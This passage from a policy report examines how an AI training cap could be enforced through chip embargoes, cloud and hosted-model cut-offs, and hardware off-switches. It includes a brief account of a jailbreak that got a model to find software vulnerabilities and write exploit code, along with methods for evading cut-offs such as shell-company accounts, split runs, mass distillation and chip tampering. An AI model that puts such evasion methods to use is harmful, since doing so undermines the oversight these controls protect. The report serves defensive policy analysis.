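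Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's compute, and its range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch drew mainly on public indictments and journalism, which document nearly 300,000. The low end would therefore be right only if prosecutors and reporters had found almost everything, which seems unlikely. The high end is much harder to judge, because smugglers who are never caught don't appear in court records.

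Epoch describes its estimate as somewhat higher than the CNAS one, with overlapping ranges. CNAS counted chips in a single year and Epoch counted compute over several, so the difference does not necessarily mean that smuggling grew. Epoch's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, not chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Customs records offer a separate check. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that the chip trade through Malaysia showed $3.8 billion of recorded imports but only $0.6 billion of recorded exports. More than $3 billion of chips may have been smuggled through Malaysia. At $25,000 each, the price Epoch assumes for an H100, that would be nearly 130,000 chips, about as many as CNAS estimated were smuggled by all routes in 2024. The gap is a good reason to investigate but weak proof by itself, because customs data are often wrong for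 innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

Smuggling is large enough to matter for a cut-off of China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including rented chips. If China lost 10% of that a year, it would need 280,000 H100-equivalents annually to replace the loss. The CNAS median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024 would cover about half of that.

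Smuggling might be harder under an agreement than it is now. Today's smugglers can buy chips from legal resellers in countries that face few restrictions, and no inspectorate tracks the chips after the sale. If a system tracked each chip from the factory, perhaps with location checks built into the hardware, far fewer chips would be unaccounted for. But a complete cut-off would raise chip prices in the state it targeted, which would make successful smuggling more profitable.

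### Chips that nobody can place

Barnett points out that smuggled chips are a particular problem for verification because they may leave no formal records for financial investigators to follow. Many legally sold chips are also hard to trace. Of the 20.2 million chips mentioned earlier, Epoch could not link 4.5 million to a particular company. About a quarter of those are in China. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners, and conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

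The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI describes a million of those as around 5% of its total. In April 2026, Epoch corrected an error that had inflated its count for other owners by about a million. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the earlier data, the remainder outside China is closer to 2.4 million. Later that month, Epoch added its smuggling estimates to China's total. An inspectorate relying on public data would have had to revise its list twice within a month.

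Even a small part of the remainder would be dangerous under a strict cap. If 1% of the 3.36 million chips were in one hidden site, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day.

The search is improving, however. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, compared with the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported. Governments could probably locate much more, because they can demand sales records from Nvidia and use their intelligence services. The state where a chip runs may know who owns it even if the public does not. Chips that the state itself is hiding, for example in military data centres, are harder to find.

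### What China makes for itself

How long a cut-off can last depends on home production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI, Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and should make 1.5 million in 2026. These add up to 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia.

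Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. But the more immediate limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, which is much scarcer than processor capacity. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. The chips that Epoch expects from Huawei in 2026 show how the company copes with the memory shortage.

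| Chip | Expected number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, which Chinese firms can make |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and most of that memory comes from the stockpile that is about to run out. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch calculates that even smuggling in ten times the entire domestic supply of memory in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

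Production at this level might replace the chips China loses each year, though it looks far too small to compete with Nvidia. The 990,000 chips that need no foreign memory equal roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 280,000 that China would lose each year at a 10% loss rate. If China started with 2.8 million H100-equivalents and made 500,000 a year, it would have 3.2 million after two years of a complete cut-off. The starting figure includes rented chips, which China could lose much sooner. Its share of world compute would still fall to about a tenth of its starting level.

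Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows what home production has achieved so far. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They estimated how much power the buildings could use by measuring the cooling equipment in satellite images, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Only two other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed it.

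Horinger's chips use about 170 megawatts, roughly twice as much per unit of compute as H100s would. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Although Horinger is China's flagship site for home-made chips, nearly all its chips are 910Cs, which mostly contain processors from Taiwan and memory from South Korea, obtained through stockpiling and smuggling.

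Still, 7% of Colossus 2 is more than enough for a forbidden training run. If all of Horinger's chips worked on the same run as efficiently as H100s, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours. The chips are probably much less efficient, because Huawei's software is less mature. At a quarter of that efficiency, the run would take a day and a half.

Training on Chinese chips has been difficult. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. The delivery company Meituan has since reported training a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the plausibility of that account as an open technical question. If the account is accurate, China already has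 the chips and the skill to break a cap of 10²⁴ without Nvidia.

A third country that lost its supply of American chips would have few other suppliers for now, since it could not count on Huawei to replace them. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded what it could make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Huawei could quickly become an option if it solved its memory shortage, or if the Chinese government decided that helping such a country was worth making some domestic customers wait.

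### Bought time or faster substitution

On one reading of this record, the controls have worked. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China, even counting China's own chips, and 72% in the United States. The main shortages in Chinese chip production are in memory and advanced lithography, both of which the controls cover. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

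The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, takes this view and argues against selling China the H200. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That seems inconsistent with Epoch's later figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase on Huawei's 2026 output would be nearly four times what Nvidia makes in 2026. The claim is plausible only if it counts just the chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei makes very few of those.

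On the other reading, the controls have pushed China to replace American technology sooner. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and the faults they find help Huawei improve its software. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, used about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 a month in 2028. Huawei has also moved production of its newest chips from TSMC to China's SMIC.

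In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) explain why even relaxing export controls may not slow the growth of Chinese chip production. In January 2026, the United States began to consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case, and some researchers estimated that China could buy almost a million. Tang and Tran expect China to use these chips to meet demand while its own production grows, and China has limited how many its firms may import. They also warn that each new condition on American chips gives China another reason to do without them. The same warning would apply to making supply conditional on safety commitments.

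Neither reading is easy to prove, because nobody knows how China would have behaved without the controls. The Chinese government was trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry long before 2022, so some of the substitution would have happened anyway. The controls probably made that effort more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers a captive market, but also made the work slower and more expensive.

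Both readings can be right because they concern different years. The memory shortage limits China now, and China's new factories will matter most towards 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China greatly expands its memory production and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is far fewer than the nearly 100 million Nvidia could make as early as 2028, but at least four times as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates all of China has today.

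## Cutting off cloud services and AI models

Chinese firms could lose access to chips they rent abroad much faster than to chips they own, because the foreign owners could close the firms' accounts. An AI provider could likewise quickly cut off anyone who uses its model over the internet instead of running a copy.

Hosted services like these share features of both tools. A provider that closes an account is refusing further supply, just as a chip maker does when it stops shipping. But nobody can stockpile computing time, so the refusal also disables the customer's access at once. Because the provider holds the machine, it doesn't need a lock inside the chip that the customer's engineers could try to break. If the two sides settle, the provider can restore the service within minutes.

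Updates and support for software that the customer runs itself are closer to ordinary conditional supply.

| Service | What stops | How soon | What the customer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented compute | Everything running on the rented chips | Minutes | Any data and model weights it has copied out |
| Hosted model | Answers from the model | Minutes | Earlier answers, and software the model wrote |
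| Updates and support | Repairs and new versions | Months or years, or when a software key expires | A working copy that slowly becomes outdated |

### What each cut-off does

Suppose the state in the earlier example had rented its 100,000 chips from a foreign cloud provider. The provider could end the forbidden five-month run on the day the inspectors reported it. Cloud providers already meter each customer's use for billing, and Tang and Tran note that providers can in principle adjust or revoke access in real time. A provider could therefore start with a lighter penalty, such as taking away half the chips, which would roughly double the time the run still needed.

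Developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the unfinished model, in case a machine fails. If the state had a recent checkpoint at home, it could resume the training run wherever it found enough chips. To prevent this, the provider would have to block downloads before closing the account. This might also cut off access to payrolls and hospital records that have nothing to do with the run.

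A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and customers send it requests over the internet. Cutting off access breaks any product that depends on the model until the customer adapts that product to another one. It would not stop a training run on the customer's own chips, though it might slow the engineers if they use the model to write code. Withdrawing a hosted model can therefore mostly only punish a breach of a training cap, while closing a rented-compute account can end it.

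Withholding updates is much slower, unless the software needs a key (a code from the vendor) to run. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, clarified its rules on such keys. If a vendor of chip-design software issues one-year keys and refuses to issue the next one, the tool stops working when the current key expires, much as expiring firmware would stop a chip.

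The United States has twice postponed a cut-off of this kind. Chavez notes that it let American users keep receiving updates for a time when it banned the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and that it licensed Huawei to keep existing networks running. In both cases, an immediate cut-off would have hurt people who had merely relied on the product.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, the American developer Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered that, until further notice, Anthropic must get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version.

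The order applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It left its older models running.

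Lutnick did not explain the concern in his letter, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration also complained that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

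Anthropic complied but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling a model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic later tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

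Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the finding. But the government lifted the order after the company improved one safeguard and promised closer cooperation, which suggests the flaw was more likely narrow than deep.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw the June order as further punishment of Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Whatever the motive, the target of an unexplained penalty has to guess how to end it.

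### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. The Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented. Kessler told the House committee that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. That helps explain how the department could act three days after the release.

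The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

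The harder legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies the same reasoning to AI, since a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights or the code.

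The government's best reply may be that a rival could collect enough answers to copy many of the model's abilities. The essay's answer is an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States excludes that version. The analogy seems sound for people in the United States but is less help to users abroad, where a different part of the export rules applies.

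On June 23, one customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge to overturn the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it had built into its own product. The government withdrew the order a week later.

An enforcer that wants to cut off a model within hours should settle its legal authority beforehand. Anthropic obeyed before arguing, but another provider might go to court first, and the violator would keep its access in the meantime.

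### How access came back

Lutnick relaxed the order in a second letter on June 26. It allowed Mythos 5 for approved American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed off, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*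 (2026) says it remained unclear how these changes had met the department's concerns, especially about foreign users.

Anthropic had not broken a binding safety commitment. An executive order of June 2 had set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part. A developer that skips the voluntary tests might reasonably expect to lose its foreign customers, so the threat has moved closer to enforcement, though the scheme remains formally voluntary.

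### What allies lost

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The British government lobbied for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). At the G7 summit in France a few days later, leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (Arab News, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*).

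Negotiating who gets access to a service can take months, even though a provider can restore it in minutes. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been in talks about using Mythos 5 days before the order. Brussels then had to take up the matter with the White House, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). ENISA began testing the model only in September, more than two months after the controls ended, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

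In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, treated the episode as proof that an American "kill switch" was real and urged Europe to build its own frontier models. The European Commission was already proposing sovereignty rules to reduce dependence on foreign providers.

Most of this damage came from the way the government wrote the order. Anthropic did not know each user's nationality, but it knew which organisations had accounts, and two weeks later it could readmit a list of them. An order that named particular organisations would have avoided interrupting service for almost everyone else. Chavez proposes that a government targeting a whole model should choose the narrowest restriction that meets its concern. For allies, Chavez would normally require notice and a chance to fix the problem, then lesser steps such as slowing the service, before a full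 cut-off.

Enforcers of an AI agreement would still have to decide who counts as the violator. If a state breaks its cap, a provider can easily identify the accounts of its ministries. It is harder to decide whether the cut-off should also cover private companies based there, their foreign subsidiaries, or citizens living abroad. A wider definition leaves fewer ways round the cut-off but harms more people who had no part in the breach.

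### Email at the International Criminal Court

Sometimes it isn't clear who cut a service off. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Chavez recounts that Khan then reportedly lost access to email hosted by Microsoft. Microsoft told the UK Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect Khan. It later corrected this testimony, after reporting indicated that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

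If the reporting is right, the court disconnected the account itself, but Microsoft left it little choice. Only one person lost an account, which is far more precise than the Anthropic order, but only because the court acted under a threat to the whole institution. According to the French AI and Digital Council, one of the court's judges, Nicolas Guillou, can no longer use American digital services because the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

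The dispute matters because a customer that wants its service back has to know whose demands to meet. Chavez suggests that the government should state which legal authority it is using, so that nobody can present a government cut-off as the provider's own decision. Providers sometimes act on their own, as SpaceX did when it limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite internet.

Cloud companies now sell protection against such orders. Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European operations, and keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop. Google offers a version of its cloud that can run without an outside connection. Chavez points out that no contract can override a sanctions order, so these measures can only slow a cut-off or make it harder to hide.

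Hosted services are a weaker enforcement tool when the cloud runs in the customer's own building with no outside connection. That customer is in much the same position as one that owns its chips. The provider can refuse updates and repairs, but it can't shut the machines down immediately unless the software needs a new key to keep running.

### Renting under another name

A cut-off works only on customers whom the provider recognises. A banned firm can open an account through a shell company, or rent from a provider in a country with weak customer checks. Tang and Tran cite reports that Chinese-linked customers have done both. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

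A firm can also spread its work over many small rentals, each below the size that triggers a check. Members of an expert group that Tang and Tran consulted thought that if a developer could split a run across ten clusters, the trigger might have to be set at a tenth the size of the run that officials want to catch. Providers would then have to compare payment details and usage patterns across many more accounts, most of which belong to universities, start-ups and other lawful users. Splitting a run also slows the violator's training, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connections between data centres are much slower than those inside one.

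Until recently, Chinese firms could usually rent chips that they weren't allowed to buy. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence to receive advanced chips, in whatever country they are based (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). That guidance covered buying chips, but under BIS's older opinions, remote use still fell outside export law.

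Two bills in Congress address renting. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to controlled technology. It was still pending at the end of June, according to Mayer Brown. The Cloud Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in the House on June 26, is much milder. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A provider that profits from a suspicious customer, or doesn't look closely, could report nothing.

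The administration acted on November 16 without either bill. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a BIS rule that requires suppliers to get a licence for any data centre worldwide that serves companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. That is equal to about 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports.

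Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had used for years. However, the rule would leave considerable gaps if used to enforce a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. At the training speed assumed earlier, 760 H100s could reach the cap in about 38 days without crossing the threshold.

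Data centres that already serve such customers also have 90 days to get a licence, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the order it received. The long notice spares ordinary customers a sudden loss of service, but even a data centre at the threshold could do more than twice the capped amount of training in that time. An enforcer could avoid this by giving notice for ordinary work and stopping large training runs immediately, if it could tell the two apart.

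The rule may be easier to enforce abroad than a general ban on remote access. Tang and Tran's experts thought it "quite doable" to limit who may use an overseas data centre, because the United States can attach conditions to the chips it exports. They thought limiting the use of data centres inside the United States was legally harder, since no chip crosses a border, and the Remote Access Security Act might still matter there. The new rule also lets the Commerce Department penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

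Tighter rules on renting compute would probably push some customers towards smuggled chips. Tang and Tran also expect demand for rented compute to fall when China can buy more chips legally. An enforcer that wants to cut off a violator's compute therefore has to block both renting and buying at the same time.

### Downloaded models and copied abilities

A provider cannot withdraw a model that users have already downloaded. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy, change it and pass it on. When the June order cut off access to Fable 5, Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic still offered, according to Axios. A state that lost every American hosted model that month could have switched to one of these models.

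The state would still need chips to run the downloaded model, so losing its rented compute at the same time would hurt much more. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a modest number of the state's own chips might keep essential services going. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that restrictions on models or chips will not fully stop them from spreading, and that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

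A violator can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities while it still has access. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, takes only an account and a very large number of questions. A later cut-off prevents the violator from getting new answers, but it keeps the ones it has and the model it trained on them. Providers can try to detect distillation early. According to the French AI and Digital Council, Fable 5 automatically slowed down when it detected repeated attempts at distillation. A violator could respond by spreading its questions over many accounts under different names.

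Distillation is also an ordinary technique that developers use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and the complaint is about using it to copy someone else's. The Harvard Law Review essay notes Anthropic's frequent warnings that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models by systematically questioning them. The French council thinks distillation almost certainly did much to help Chinese laboratories catch up, though it gives no figures.

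If the council is right, cutting off access could noticeably widen the gap within a model generation or two, as long as the provider also catches the disguised accounts. If distillation has mattered less than the council thinks, the violator would lose less, and its own researchers could make up more of the difference. Either way, one successful copy could help many other states, because a developer that distils a hosted model can publish the resulting model's weights.

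## How a chip can be disabled from a distance

If a violator keeps its own chips in its own building, an outsider has no cloud account to close. An "off" signal sent to a receiver built into each chip would work only if it arrived, and Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send such a signal to a chip in an unknown place, behind physical shielding and without an internet connection. A state that had just broken its cap would have a strong reason to disconnect its chips from the internet.

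Workable designs therefore use a dead man's switch, which stops a device unless fresh permission keeps arriving. (The name comes from train controls that apply the brakes if the driver lets go.) Unplugging the network cable no longer helps the violator, because it also cuts off the permission the chip needs to keep running.

Remote disablement is also a way of withholding a supply. The enforcer declines to send the next operating licence, a signed digital permission that is valid for a limited time or amount of use, and does nothing to the chip itself. The main difference from an embargo on chips is how soon the violator runs out of what is being withheld.

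| What the enforcer withholds | What the violator still has | When that runs out |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | The chips it owns | Over years |
| Updates to firmware that expires | The current version | Within about three months |
| Operating licences | Its unused allowance | Within days |
| A hosted service | No access | At once |

In the earlier example, a state with 100,000 chips starts a forbidden training run that would take nearly five months. If it had renewed its firmware the day before, it could finish about 60% of the run before the firmware expired. With week-long licences, it could finish about 5%. A week is still long enough for a smaller violation, since 100,000 chips can do 24 times the capped amount of training in that time.

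### How the licences work

Petrie's switch consists of thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread throughout the chip. Each block controls some simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. The blocks work independently, and each goes through the same steps:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls does not work.
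2. The block generates a random number that it will use only once. The chip sends this number, usually through its owner, to the authoriser, the party that issues licences.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a private key that it keeps secret. The result is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key, which the manufacturer has built into the circuit.
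5. If the signature is genuine and belongs to the current number, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation uses up one unit. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip until a new licence arrives.

The public key can check signatures but cannot create them, so an owner who reads it out of the chip cannot use it to make a licence. The one-time number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, so a repeat is extremely unlikely. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block received two licences a day for five years, the authoriser would issue about 36 trillion licences. The chance that a new number matched an earlier one would then be about 1 in 10²⁵.

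The allowance counts operations instead of days, so the block doesn't need a clock that the enforcer can trust. A one-day licence covers enough operations for one day at full speed, or two days at half speed. The allowance also resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. This helps against smuggling, since anyone who unplugs a chip to move it loses the remaining operations. But it would annoy honest owners, who could not restart after a power cut until the authoriser replied.

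Petrie uses this many blocks to make physical attacks harder. Someone attacking a computer system normally has to succeed only once, but here the attacker would have to get past thousands of separate circuits without damaging the chip. If an attack works on any given block 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that it works on all 10,000 is about 1 in 22,000.

Ten thousand blocks would fill about 0.5% of a chip the size of an H100. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate, and the rest of the block adds little. Ten thousand blocks would therefore have about 400 million transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. Chip designers routinely add circuits from other firms, so including these would be standard procedure.

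Every block needs its own licence, so the state in the example would need a billion of them at each renewal. A typical signature is only 64 bytes, so a billion would fit on a small portable drive. Data centres that stay offline for security could receive their licences by courier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) similarly argues for licences that the hardware checks locally and the owner renews by physical delivery, with inspections where necessary.

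### Expiring firmware and location locks

An earlier design by Petrie put the licence check in firmware and relied on security hardware that chips already have. Petrie still considers this the fastest way to get a hardware-backed off-switch into use. The design is vulnerable to attackers with physical access because they can concentrate on a single point.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design, called FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which could read everything going into and out of the chip and enforce rules on it. This "guarantee processor" would block the chip unless it received regular firmware updates, for example every three months.

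The parties could shorten the interval if they expected trouble. But the change would presumably arrive in an update, and a state planning a violation could delay installing the update until its old firmware expired. It would be safer to shorten the interval well before a crisis.

The second processor could make the penalty much more precise. Petrie's security blocks count operations without any information about their purpose, so refusing licences to a data centre stops hospital software along with the training run. A guarantee processor could require a licence only for computations above a certain size, or require several states to approve each large run. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a list of permitted workloads that nobody could revoke later, which would let the enforcer stop the five-month run while the hospital software kept running.

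That precision depends on the processor detecting a large training run even when the operator does not want it to. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the technology is feasible, but expect early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. They also think FlexHEGs could govern only frontier AI, which leaves out any model that developers can train on ordinary chips.

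The same hardware could enforce a location lock, which lets a chip run only if it can show that it is near a trusted landmark. A server at a known place could, for example, send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves very little, because networks are often slow. Barnett recommends that governments require new AI chips to have always-on location checks and not to work without them.

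Location locks are useful against smuggling but much less useful against a state that breaks its commitment. The state in the example runs its forbidden training in its own data centres, where the chips are supposed to be. To stop the run, the enforcer would have to remove those data centres from the permitted area, which would also stop everything else running in them.

An enforcer can also refuse licences to chips reported missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of how feasible such mechanisms are, describes this as a response to chips diverted to another country. The enforcer doesn't have to find a missing chip, but it does have to know which chip each request comes from. A purely random number does not identify the chip, but Petrie describes a variant that would, by building the number from the block's identity and a running count of its licences.

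An enforcer can also slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. The same review describes a scheme from RAND, a US research organisation, in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. The 100,000 chips in the example would then do the work of 1,000, and the five-month run would take about 40 years. They could still reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so this penalty works far better against huge runs than against small ones. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a continuous control instead of an on/off switch, so an enforcer could start by halving the speed of a violator's chips.

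All these penalties are easy to undo, since a chip can start again as soon as it receives a valid licence or update. If somebody tampered with a FlexHEG enclosure, it could destroy its own chip by blowing tiny fuses, but Petrie and colleagues keep that mechanism separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

### What could go wrong

Physical tampering is the most obvious danger, because the violator has the chips and can open them. Petrie argues that altering the circuits would risk ruining the chip, because they are extremely small, number in the thousands on each chip, and sit right beside logic the chip needs.

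These defences are mainly meant for a different opponent from the one in the example. Petrie's primary threat is a non-state group with perhaps $1 billion that secretly tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. Petrie treats a state that openly attacks its chips as the "ambitious" case, which is the one that matters most for a treaty. At $25,000 each, 100,000 H100s are worth $2.5 billion, so a state could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on breaking the lock and still gain more than it spent. It could also afford to ruin a few thousand chips in the attempt. The lock might only delay such a state, but a year's delay would still be a serious penalty.

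A fault in the design or the cryptography could be worse than tampering, because an attack that works on one block may work on every copy. The odds of 1 in 22,000 apply only if each block resists independently. Petrie would therefore put several kinds of block in each chip, with different cryptography or none at all. Auditors would check the final design and take apart a sample of finished chips, in case somebody had altered the design during manufacturing. Petrie and colleagues would make the FlexHEG design fully open source, so that every party could look for faults.

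Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, however many blocks the chips had. If every copy of the keys were lost, the chips would stop working permanently. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several countries, storing them in secure hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. More backups make loss less likely but create more opportunities for theft. Petrie would also require several independent parties to sign together, and choosing those parties is as much a political problem as a technical one.

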